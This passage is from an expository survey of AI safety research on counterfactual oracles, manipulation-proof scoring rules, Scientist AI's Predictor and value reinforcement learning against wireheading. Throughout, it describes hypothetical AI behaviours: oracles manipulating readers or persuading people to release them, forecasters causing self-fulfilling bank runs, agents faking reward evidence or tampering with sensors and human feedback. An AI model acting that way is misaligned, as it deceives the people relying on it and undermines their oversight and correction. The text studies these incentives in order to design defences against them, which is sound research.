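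Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may therefore ignore a real update to its reward function if nobody would have made that update under the safe policy. This undermines one of the main reasons for learning from people during deployment, which is that they can correct the reward function when the agent finds an exploit. If the safe policy would never have found the exploit, nobody would have made the correction under that policy, so the agent can keep using the exploit even if it understands why people object.

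A designer could let people change the learning process while the agent is running, but Armstrong and colleagues expect any process that allows this to be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what their words mean. For example, if the agent is to do what a parent would have told it, they need to define "parent" and "asking" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy the definitions in an unintended way.

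Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent uses counterfactual learning but plans as if nobody would ever change its learning process. It would then have no reason to prevent or cause such a change. If the counterfactual feedback turned out to be poor, the user could replace the learning process with one that always returns the currently installed reward function, and correct that function directly.

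## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read them

The counterfactual approach also applies to oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can change the world through people who act on its answers, even though it can't act directly and so seems safer than an agent.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer.

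### How a reward for accuracy encourages manipulation

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

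f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, which holds at the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the AI aims to minimise its expected squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

| Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

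The AI does best by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one 94.6% likely. It could have published an accurate forecast of 0.1 and left the bank fairly safe, but it gains by making a run nearly certain because near-certain events are easier to predict.

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a more extreme case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, some answer would persuade people to release it, and escaping would give it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer to any question.

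### Hiding some answers at random

The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer. This is an erasure event.
4. If an erasure occurs, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until it can read the true value of F from a source chosen in advance, gives the oracle a score S(F, o), and ends the episode.
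5. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.

The score should make an honest estimate the best answer. A proper scoring rule does this: its expected value is highest when o equals E(F), the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke construct such rules from any smooth, strictly convex function g (one whose graph always curves upward):

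S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

The expected score is g(o) + (E(F) − o) · g′(o), which is the height at E(F) of the tangent to the graph of g at o. The graph lies above this tangent everywhere except at o, so the expected score is below g(E(F)) unless o = E(F).

Let I be 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is I · S(F, o), so its expected reward is

E(I · S(F, o)) = P(erased) · E(S(F, o) | erased)

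The oracle can't change P(erased), so it maximises the expected score given an erasure. In that case nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect F:

E(F | erased, o) = E(F | erased)

Since the scoring rule is proper, the best answer is o = E(F | erased), the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody sees its answer. An answer that persuades people to release the oracle earns nothing, because the oracle has already shut down with zero reward by the time anyone reads it.

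### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecasts, the companies earn 25, 24, and so on down to 0. If people read a forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast

If people read a forecast of 6 for the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, since the company would then earn 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle that minimised its squared error on published forecasts would therefore choose 10.5, and publishing that forecast would raise the company's profit 75% above its undisturbed level.

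Other proper scoring rules can encourage worse manipulation. With g(o) = o², the rule above becomes F² − (F − o)². If the oracle can't affect F, maximising this is equivalent to minimising squared error. But if people read the forecast, the oracle can also gain by raising F². For this company, the oracle's score would be 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as the forecast rises. If it forecast 20, the company would earn only 16.2, but the oracle would score 248, compared with 110.25 for the accurate forecast of 10.5. A counterfactual oracle forecasts 6 under either rule.

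The network learnt only from erased episodes, where its error fell to zero. Its published forecasts remained inaccurate because it was predicting what would happen if nobody read them. Once it has learnt the undisturbed profits, every company earns 30% more than its published forecast. The error is 1.8 for the company in the example and 7.5 for the most profitable one. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error is about 19.1, and further training can't reduce it. The forecasts still rank the companies correctly.

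The experiment illustrates the difference between the two predictions. It doesn't test whether the design would stop a capable system from manipulating people, because this network couldn't plan around its readers.

### What the proof assumes

The oracle must have no control over erasures. If its score is minus the squared error, which is never positive, it has an incentive to prevent erasures, because it gets a reward of zero when people read its answer. If its scores are positive, it has an incentive to cause erasures. The oracle also mustn't be able to predict whether an erasure will happen. If it knew that people would read its answer, every answer would get a reward of zero, and it would have no incentive to give an honest one.

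The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate. Erasure hides the answer from people, but the scorer still receives it, and an oracle that could corrupt the scorer would gain more from doing so than from answering well.

The episode must end before anyone reads the answer. If the same oracle could earn rewards on later questions, it could use a published answer to make later events easier to predict.

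Finally, people mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. Suppose they did so for the company with an undisturbed profit of 6. The second oracle would answer 6, people would read it, and the company would earn 7.8. The first oracle would predict this and answer 7.8, if we ignore the small chance of a second erasure. But people want to know the value of F if they read neither oracle's answer, which is 6. With a third oracle in reserve, the first would answer 8.88. As people add more replacements, its answer approaches 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to avoid.

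*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a broader version of this warning. It suggests asking a predictive model about a world where people ignore its output, and where there are no other predictive models or people ignore those too. People would really commit to ignoring the output whenever a random number generator produced a certain result, so the imagined world would differ little from the real one. But the model might still have an incentive to manipulate people if it optimized for more than its current prediction, or if it treated its answer as linked to the choices of similar systems that it can't affect causally.

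### Which questions it can answer

The design works well when people want to know what will happen if they don't get an answer. For example, if managers ask how many accidents their factory will have, a counterfactual oracle predicts the number to expect if nobody sees its answer, and the managers can then prevent those accidents. An oracle scored on published answers might avoid giving a useful warning, because people could act on it and make the prediction wrong.

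It also works well when the answer doesn't affect the outcome, since the counterfactual and actual values are then the same. Answers can be long, and people can ask several questions at once by adding up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely value along with its probability. This requires g to be increasing as well as convex. The expected score for an honest probability q is g(q), so the oracle does best by naming the value with the highest probability.

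However, the scorer must be able to measure the outcome after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If doctors would test the treatment only after reading an encouraging answer, an erasure leaves the scorer with nothing to measure. People would have to run the trial without seeing the answer, which they can expect to do only occasionally. If erasures are that rare, the oracle may need many questions to learn anything.

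An oracle with this design can't predict what will happen once people have read its answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that people who ask a question know they will read the reply, so if their beliefs affect the outcome, a counterfactual answer describes the wrong situation. This is why the oracle in the company experiment predicts 6 but the company earns 7.8. The objection matters less for a warning, because readers want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

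Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a low-bandwidth oracle for questions where people must act on the answer. It chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This limits the damage an answer can do but doesn't remove the oracle's incentive to influence people. If people ask which share will rise most, the oracle may name one that will rise because investors follow its advice.

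### Erasing the answer only in the oracle's plans

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that doesn't need real erasures. It learns a model of how the world responds to the text on its screen. To choose an answer, it uses a modified version of the model in which people see a blank screen whatever answer it picks. It estimates how well each possible answer would predict the later state of this imagined world, then displays the best one on the real screen.

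The oracle is scored in an imagined world that its answer can't affect, so it can't raise its score by influencing people. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this for Armstrong and O'Rourke's design with a diagram of two linked worlds, one actual and one counterfactual. The answer affects the actual world, but no path leads from that world to the reward.

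In Holtman's version, people can read every answer, but the oracle has to predict what would happen if the screen were blank without having seen that happen. For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the oracle would learn from published forecasts that profit equals 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. If it treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it would predict a profit of 4.2, when the company would earn 6. Real erasures prevent this mistake by showing the oracle what happens without a forecast, and Holtman compares them to exploration. As a substitute, he suggests using past occasions when the screen answered an unrelated question, which told people as little about the current question as a blank screen would. His design has the same problem with second oracles, since people in the imagined world may consult another oracle when their screen stays blank.

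### Forecasts that take their readers into account

Other researchers have looked for ways to score forecasts that people do read. Oesterheld and colleagues show that proper scoring rules generally don't make accurate forecasts score best in this setting. For every strictly proper rule, they construct cases where only one forecast is accurate and an inaccurate one scores higher. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

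If there are only two outcomes and forecasts have a limited effect on them, a suitable scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast as accurate as desired. But such a rule must penalise the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, and the forecaster still prefers some accurate forecasts to others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs rules that discourage manipulation in a two-outcome model that includes audits.

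An alternative is to change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that repeatedly adjust a forecast to fit the latest outcomes, without accounting for how the new forecast will affect later outcomes. For the company in the example, the forecasts go from 6 to 7.8 to 8.88 and approach 10.5. For the bank, they approach 0.1 if the first forecast is below 0.6, and 0.9 if it is above. The forecaster has no incentive to cause a bank run, but its first forecast may still lead to one.

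Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each response people might make. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) describe a case where forecasting many Covid cases leads to social distancing, which keeps cases low, while forecasting few cases leads to no distancing and many cases. No single forecast can be right, but separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be right. They prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail in general, because the forecaster can influence which response people choose. One of their remedies scores a forecast by an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probabilities it brings about. Every accurate forecast then gets the same top score, so the forecaster gains nothing by making the world more predictable.

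Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example of a forecaster steering a choice. A person chooses between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. With a logarithmic scoring rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69, because the person takes the better action. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the person takes the worse one. Its result is easier to predict, so the forecaster expects a higher score of −0.56.

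Hudson proposes making two or more forecasters compete by giving each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. Making the outcome more predictable raises all the forecasters' own scores equally, so none of them gains from it. He proves that, with a suitable rule for choosing between actions, the person takes the best action in every equilibrium and all the forecasts about that action are honest. The basic theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

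### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own that builds explanations of the world and computes the probabilities of answers to questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop its predictive component, the Predictor. They train it to match the probabilities that a fixed body of data supports under Bayes' rule. No training signal may reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of using its predictions, a condition they call consequence-invariant training. People can add consequences they later observe to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

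A counterfactual oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. The Predictor can estimate what will happen if people read a particular answer, and a separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to release. The Scaffold searches for a probability q that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing q. In the bank example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all qualify, and a Scaffold designed to avoid harm would choose 0.1. The Scaffold still has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts, but designers can write its criteria explicitly and people can audit them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* instead proposes answering with a self-consistent set of values, which removes the need to choose between them.

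According to *AI Safety* (2026), consequence-invariant training removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people. Bengio and colleagues prove a more limited result, an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both numbers are small but don't measure either, and they don't provide a complete algorithm for preparing the data.

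Bengio and colleagues also give a formal test for consequence-invariance, based on swapping futures that were equally likely before training. In their example, a marker moves left or right at random, and published forecasts shift the odds. A Predictor that passes the test can't steer the marker toward a point on the right from both sides, because it would have to treat the mirror-image point on the left the same way. It could still steer the marker toward the centre, which stays put when left and right swap. They require the training process to pass this test, but they don't require every Predictor it produces to pass.

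Hudson lists several ways a forecaster could come to influence outcomes without its designers intending it. One is that customers may prefer whichever competing product's forecasts come true most often, even though consequence-invariant training stops developers from choosing between versions of a Predictor by their results after release. Another is that a model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it can tell that its forecasts affect events. Bengio and colleagues reply that sustained manipulation would require many coordinated errors, which nothing in training would favour. Their guarantee covers only the Predictor, not the safety of agents that developers build with it.

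## Reward as evidence about a fixed utility function

A counterfactual oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it has no reason to influence them. An agent that acts in the world can rarely be kept this separate from what scores it, because its reward sensor is part of that world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes another protection for such agents. In value reinforcement learning (VRL), the reward signal is evidence about a fixed but unknown utility function, and the agent may take only actions it doesn't expect to distort this evidence.

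VRL is meant to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of earning the reward. A moderately intelligent chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss will try to win. A more intelligent one might alter its sensors so that they always report 1. A program that maximised a utility function of the board itself would gain nothing by altering its sensors, since that doesn't win the game. But the designers would have to write that utility function, perhaps in terms of an internal representation of the world that they can't read. VRL is meant to combine the convenience of a reward signal with a goal about the world.

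### The principal's judgement and the sensor's report

The agent takes a single action a, which leads to a state s. The state covers the condition of the agent's sensors as well as the rest of the world. A principal, which may be a person or a program, judges the state by the true utility function u* and gives it an *inner reward*:

ř = u*(s)

The agent never sees the inner reward. It sees the *observed reward*

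r = d_s(ř)

where the delusion function d_s describes what the sensors do to the signal in state s. If they work properly, d_s leaves every reward unchanged and the state is undeluded. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, d_s turns every reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, B, concerns what will happen: B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r there. Any agent that plans with a model of its world needs something like B. The second, C, concerns what is valuable. It starts with a prior probability C(u) for each possible utility function u. When the agent observes r in state s, it rules out every utility function that gives s a different score:

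C(u | s, r) = C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s)

The bracket is 1 if u gives s the score r, and 0 otherwise. C(r | s) is the total prior probability of the utility functions that give s the score r.

This update treats the observed reward as if it were the inner reward, so B and C can assign different probabilities to the same reward. Suppose the possible rewards are −1, 0 and 1, and the agent has no idea which states are good. If it makes its sensor always read 1, a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B but 1/3 under C. VRL uses these differences to identify the actions the agent must not take.

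### Why treating reward as evidence isn't enough

The VRL value of an action is the expected utility of the resulting state, judged by the beliefs the agent will have once it has seen the reward:

V(a) = Σ_s Σ_r B(s | a) · B(r | s) · Σ_u C(u | s, r) · u(s)

After the agent observes r in state s, the only utility functions left are those that give s the score r. Their average score for s must also be r, so the last sum is simply r:

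V(a) = Σ_s Σ_r B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

This is the expected observed reward. An agent that can choose any action therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser, even though it treats the reward only as evidence.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions:

| | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
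|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The program can also choose any delusion for its sensor. If it loses and fixes the sensor at 1, only u₂ fits the evidence, so the probability of u₂ rises to 1. This plan is worth 1, because a lost game is worth 1 under u₂. The neutral position is worth 0 under both functions, so the unconstrained program loses on purpose and fakes the evidence that losing was its goal.

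The equivalence with reward maximisation holds only if C gives nonzero probability to every reward the agent might observe, and the chess example doesn't quite meet this condition. Neither utility function gives the neutral position a score of 1, so if the program fixes its sensor at 1 there, the formula for updating its beliefs divides zero by zero. An ordinary reward maximiser would value this plan as highly as losing with a fixed sensor, but Everitt and Hutter give it a value of 0. The discrepancy disappears if the class of utility functions allows every reward in every state.

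### Consistency-preserving actions

An action a is *consistency-preserving* if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

An action is consistency-preserving if the rewards the agent predicts from it match the rewards implied by the agent's beliefs about utility. The constrained VRL agent takes the consistency-preserving action with the highest value V(a). Everitt and Hutter show in two steps that this constraint removes the incentive to wirehead.

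1. Average the agent's later belief in a utility function u over the rewards it might see in state s. Because the action is consistency-preserving, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s):

   Σ_r B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) = Σ_r C(r | s) · C(u) · [u(s) = r] / C(r | s) = C(u)

The factors C(r | s) cancel, and u assigns s exactly one score, so only C(u) remains. So the agent can't expect its belief in any utility function to rise or fall. This is Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, applied in each state separately.

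2. Substitute C(u) into the value of the action:

   V(a) = Σ_s Σ_u B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

This is the paper's Theorem 14. The formula no longer contains the reward signal, so the agent ranks the permitted actions only by the states they lead to, using its prior beliefs about what is valuable.

The agent can still learn. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Deluding yourself would be like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

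The first step also works for other kinds of evidence, because it only requires that, for each utility function, the probabilities C gives to the possible observations add up to 1. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, r could be a person's action, and C could give the probability that someone with utility function u would take it. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent could manipulate this evidence too, and they expect that their construction can be adapted to it.

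With a reward signal, the equivalence with reward maximisation gives a shorter proof. The value of any action is its expected reward. If B and C agree in every state, the expected reward in each state equals the state's expected utility. So the constrained agent still maximises reward, but only among actions for which reward and utility agree on average.

This also bears on whether B and C must agree in every state or only on average over the states an action might lead to, a question the paper leaves open. For a single action, agreement on average is enough for Theorem 14 to hold, provided the later beliefs are always defined, because expected reward depends only on each reward's overall probability. The agent could then foresee how its beliefs would shift in a particular state, but it would have no incentive to cause the shift.

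### A restriction on actions

VRL leaves the underlying learning process riggable. In the chess example, losing with a fixed sensor raises the probability of u₂ to 1, while losing with a working sensor leaves it at 1/3 on average. The two actions therefore lead to different average utility functions, which unriggability rules out. The average is the same for all actions only after the designer removes any that fail the test.

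Counterfactual learning, by contrast, changes what counts as evidence about the goal and leaves every action available, so the agent gains nothing by forging a note. A VRL agent would still believe a forged signal if it received one. It avoids this only by recognising in advance that an action would forge the signal and not taking that action, so it has no protection against forgeries by anyone else.

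### Which delusions pass the test

If the chess program loses with a working sensor, it expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The action is consistency-preserving, and by Theorem 14 its value is

(2/3) · (−1) + (1/3) · 1 = −1/3

The neutral position is worth 0, so the constrained program no longer wants to lose.

Everitt and Hutter add that two delusions also pass the test, one that turns every reward into 0 and one that swaps 1 and −1. This is true in the neutral position, where the inner reward is certainly 0 and both delusions leave it at 0, but false in the lost game. The table shows the result of applying each delusion to the inner rewards the program expects in the lost game.

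| Sensor in the lost game | B's probabilities for −1, 0 and 1 | C's probabilities for −1, 0 and 1 | Passes | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Always 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 0 |
| Signs swapped | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Always 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No | 1 |

The mistake about swapped signs matters because the program would use this delusion if it could. Losing with swapped signs has an expected reward of 1/3, more than the 0 it gets in the neutral position. The paper gives the action a value of −1/3, but that figure comes from Theorem 14, which covers only actions that pass the test. Under the definition as written, the program can't take this action, so the paper is still right that the program avoids losing.

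The constant-zero delusion is less clear-cut. Neither utility function gives a lost game a score of 0, so the program's beliefs after observing that score are undefined. If the program kept its prior beliefs after such an impossible observation, the delusion would leave them unchanged, which may be why the paper includes it. The delusion still fails the definition, because B gives a reward of 0 a probability of 1 and C gives it a probability of 0.

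With three rewards there are 27 possible delusion functions, counting the one that changes nothing. Nine pass the test in the neutral position and three pass it in the lost game. All of these leave unchanged every reward that the program thinks it could receive in that position, so in this example no delusion that makes a difference passes the test.

That depends on the unequal prior. If u₁ and u₂ each had probability 1/2, swapping the signs in a lost game would leave both rewards with probability 1/2, and the delusion would pass the test. A principal who wanted the program to win would send −1, but the program would see 1 and conclude with certainty that it was supposed to lose. The program gains nothing by swapping the signs, since a lost game is worth 0 to it with or without the delusion, but the test doesn't rule it out. This is another example of the gap between unriggable and uninfluenceable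 learning.

### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the design in a model with 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversing the sign of every reward, always reporting −3, or always reporting 3. Rewards are whole numbers from −3 to 3. There are ten possible utility functions, built from constants, straight lines and sine waves, and the prior favours the simpler ones. The agent acts once, by choosing a state.

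The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. The constrained VRL agent first inferred C to high precision from its reward predictions in two undeluded states, then chose among the consistency-preserving actions. Under most settings, these led only to states with working sensors. Even sign reversal usually failed the consistency test, because the prior over utility functions wasn't symmetric.

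The experiment confirms that the test can be computed and excludes the intended states in a small model. But the researchers built B from an exact description of what each sensor condition does to the reward, so the agent could predict the effect of every delusion perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the test performs when an agent has to learn how its sensors can fail.

### Getting B and C to agree

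The test can distinguish honest actions from delusions only if B and C agree wherever the sensors work. Everitt and Hutter assume this agreement, and also that at least one available action passes the test. If C were slightly wrong about an ordinary state, the test would rule out even innocent actions that lead there. The same would happen if the agent learnt more about the principal's judgements than C reflected.

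One way to make B and C agree is to derive C from B. The designers need a few states in which they are sure the sensors work, perhaps because they ran or simulated the agent there. In such a state, the probability that B gives to each reward must equal the total probability that C gives to the utility functions that assign that reward. This gives a set of linear equations for C.

In the chess example, the neutral position provides no information, since both utility functions score it 0. One lost game with a working sensor is enough, because the probability B assigns to a reward of −1 there equals the probability of u₁. With ten utility functions and seven rewards, as in the experiment, the designers need at least two states. If no prior fits exactly, they can use the closest fit, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how much error the method can tolerate.

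One can use the equivalence with reward maximisation to estimate the tolerance for a single decision. Suppose the test let the probability of each reward differ by up to δ. The chess program could then fake just enough rewards to raise the probability of seeing 1 after a loss from 1/3 to 1/3 + δ. Losing would be worth −1/3 + 2δ, which beats the neutral position only if δ is more than 1/6. If the options were closer in value without faked rewards, a smaller tolerance could change the agent's choice.

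The designers could instead start with C and construct B from it. This guarantees that the two agree, but the designers would have to specify how the sensors change the inner reward in every state. Everitt and Hutter doubt that anyone could do this in most settings. Designers who could do it would hardly need the test, because the agent could predict the inner reward and maximise it directly.

### Delusion by accident

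Theorem 14 shows that the agent has no incentive to delude itself, but not that it will avoid delusion. Everitt and Hutter therefore also assume that the sensors keep working unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. They argue that tampering usually takes effort, so an agent with nothing to gain from it is unlikely to do it. They also expect the agent to prefer better information about its utility function, and altering a signal can never make it more informative.

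This second argument applies only if the agent can use the information in a later decision. In the theorem's setting, the agent acts once and the episode ends. The formula for its value contains only its prior beliefs, so the agent is indifferent between a perfect signal and a useless one.

The assumption about accidents is also doubtful. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. A VRL robot that had never been in the shower wouldn't foresee this. Its B and C could agree about the shower, so stepping in would pass the test.

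After the short circuit, the robot would rule out every utility function that didn't give the shower the maximum score. If it made another decision with these new beliefs, C would assign probability 1 to the maximum reward in the shower. B would soon do the same, since the sensor reports that reward every time. The two would then agree again, so the test would let the robot return to the shower. The test detects delusions that the agent foresees, but an unforeseen delusion can corrupt the beliefs the test relies on.

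The 2017 paper proves a related result about an agent that knows its rewards may be corrupt. The agent treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward and maximises the expected true reward. The paper makes several assumptions that simplify the task: the agent can reach every state and stay there, only a limited number of states are corrupt, and many states have high true rewards. Even under these assumptions, the agent does almost as badly as possible in some problems with some priors.

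The evidence-based agent's average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the truth, approaches 1 − 1/N in the worst case, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With ten such states, the worst-case loss approaches 0.9. An ordinary reward maximiser does equally badly. The evidence-based agent has no incentive to seek corrupt rewards, but it can't tell which states are corrupt. It settles on a state whose observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

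VRL avoids this difficulty by assuming that sensors fail only when the agent intends them to. The 2017 paper's more positive results rely on richer evidence. For instance, if the agent can learn about the shower while it is somewhere else, a short circuit in the shower can't affect all of the agent's information about the shower.

### Utility functions that value the signal

Theorem 14 removes the reward signal from the agent's value, but the signal can return through the utility functions themselves. A utility function scores the whole state, and the state includes the sensors. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function that scores a state by the reward the sensor reports:

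u(s) = d_s(u′(s))

where u′ produces the inner reward. An agent with this utility function would value a sensor fixed at 1 for its own sake. If u′ is the true utility function, u matches the observed reward in every state, whether or not the sensors work. No reward the agent could ever see would rule it out.

The problem doesn't arise if every utility function in the class ignores the condition of the sensors. But to exclude utility functions that depend on it, the designers must know which part of the state represents the sensors, and VRL was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

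Everitt and Hutter therefore consider utility functions that depend only slightly on the sensors. If changing the sensors can change the utility by at most ε, a delusion can add at most ε to the value of an otherwise identical outcome. To construct such functions, they suggest representing the state as a string of bits, scoring every short stretch of the string by the same rule, and adding up the scores. The sensors would then have little effect if they took up only a small part of the string. The layout of the string would also have to roughly match that of the world, and the principal would have to care about all parts of the world about equally, for example by valuing each happy person the same wherever they lived. Everitt and Hutter aren't sure any of this is necessary, since functions that value the signal may have too little prior probability to affect the agent's choices.

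### More than one action

The constrained agent ends up maximising expected utility under its prior. An agent built to do this directly would behave the same way when choosing a single action, but over many steps it would never learn if it always used the same prior. If it instead used its latest beliefs at each step, its goal would change each time, and it would have a reason to prevent its later selves from learning. Everitt and Hutter avoid these problems by scoring actions with the beliefs the agent will have afterwards, for much the same reason that the household robot had to be scored by its final reward function. But they prove their theorem only for one action and list the extension to many as an open problem.

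They took it up two years later. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe an agent that plans over many steps while a separate component, the reward predictor, learns a reward function from data that people supply. Let q(R | h) be the predictor's probability for the reward function R after history h, which now includes those data. The agent may follow a policy π after hₘ only if, for every R,

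q(R | hₘ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · q(R | hₙ)

The left side is the predictor's present belief, and the right side is the belief the agent expects it to have at the end. The predictor's beliefs correspond to C, and the agent's predictions, based on its prior ξ, correspond to B. If the agent planned to feed the predictor false data favouring an easy reward function, it would expect the probability of that function to rise, and the policy would fail the condition.

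This test has the same weakness as any condition on averages. The chess player that inverts its reward before a coin toss would pass the test and still lose on purpose.

The formal theorem in the 2018 report uses a stricter condition. The equation must hold separately for every sequence of actions and observations that might follow, and the agent averages only over the data that people supply. This rules out the chess player, but it also rules out plans that it should allow. Suppose a household robot thinks cooking and washing are equally likely to be the right task, and plans to ask its owner and then obey. If we know that the robot went on to cook, we know that the owner said "cook". Given that sequence of actions, the predictor's probability for cooking is 1 instead of 1/2, so the plan fails the condition.

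The same happens to any policy under which the robot's later actions reveal what it was told about its goal. Under the stricter condition, the proof scores every permitted plan using the predictor's present beliefs, so information about the goal has no value. This drawback did not show up in the 2016 paper because the agent took no later action that could use what it learnt.

The report raises a different worry, that no policy may pass if the agent can already predict what the predictor will learn. It suggests comparing the expected belief with the one a default policy would produce, instead of with the present belief. As with counterfactual learning, somebody has to choose the default policy.

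### One set of beliefs instead of two

The 2018 report also describes a design that doesn't need a test. It combines the agent and the reward predictor into one Bayesian reasoner, whose prior covers both the world and a fixed true reward function. Every policy then satisfies the equation above, by conservation of expected evidence. This is uninfluenceable learning, though the report doesn't call it that. According to Everitt and Hutter, its main drawback is practical, since engineers like to build systems from separate parts and full Bayesian reasoning often requires too much computation.

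Their theorems for both designs rule out only what they call a *direct* incentive to corrupt the data. To isolate this incentive, they compare two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities and differ only in the data that reach the predictor. Neither design gives the agent a reason to prefer one policy over the other. They call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a policy that leaves the data intact usually gives the agent more information, which changes how it acts.

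Corrupt data can still mislead the agent indirectly. In one of the report's examples, an action corrupts the next batch of data so that it gives the maximum reward for repeating the action. An agent that relies on its predictor's current estimate might take the action once for some other reason and then repeat it forever. People could discourage this by supplying data beforehand that gives the action a score of 0, but a more thorough corruption could overwrite that data too.

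Everitt and colleagues replaced the 2018 report with their paper on reward tampering, which analyses multi-step problems using causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with separate symbols for the agent's decisions and its rewards. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to its reward, but such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. In VRL, a path leads from the action through the sensor to the reward, and the test does not remove it. The diagram alone therefore can't show that a VRL agent is safe from wireheading, and the case for the design depends on how well B and C identify the actions to forbid.

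## Tampering with human feedback

An agent can distort the evidence it gets from people, just as it can distort sensor readings. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering, and they use causal influence diagrams to look for designs that give an agent no reason to do it. They model an agent that learns its reward function from a user while pursuing it.

### The expert and the fool

At each step t the world is in a state Sₜ, and the user supplies some data Dₜ, such as a demonstration, an instruction or a choice between two behaviours. A reward model RM turns all the data so far into a reward function:

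Θₜ = RM(D₁, …, Dₜ)

The agent's reward at step t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), the score that Θₜ gives to the current state. Everitt and colleagues call this reward model naive because it treats the data as accurate, however the agent obtained them.

The agent can therefore raise its reward by changing the world or by changing the data. In the diagram, one path runs from its action through the state to the reward, and another runs through the data. Designers usually want the agent to use only the path through the state.

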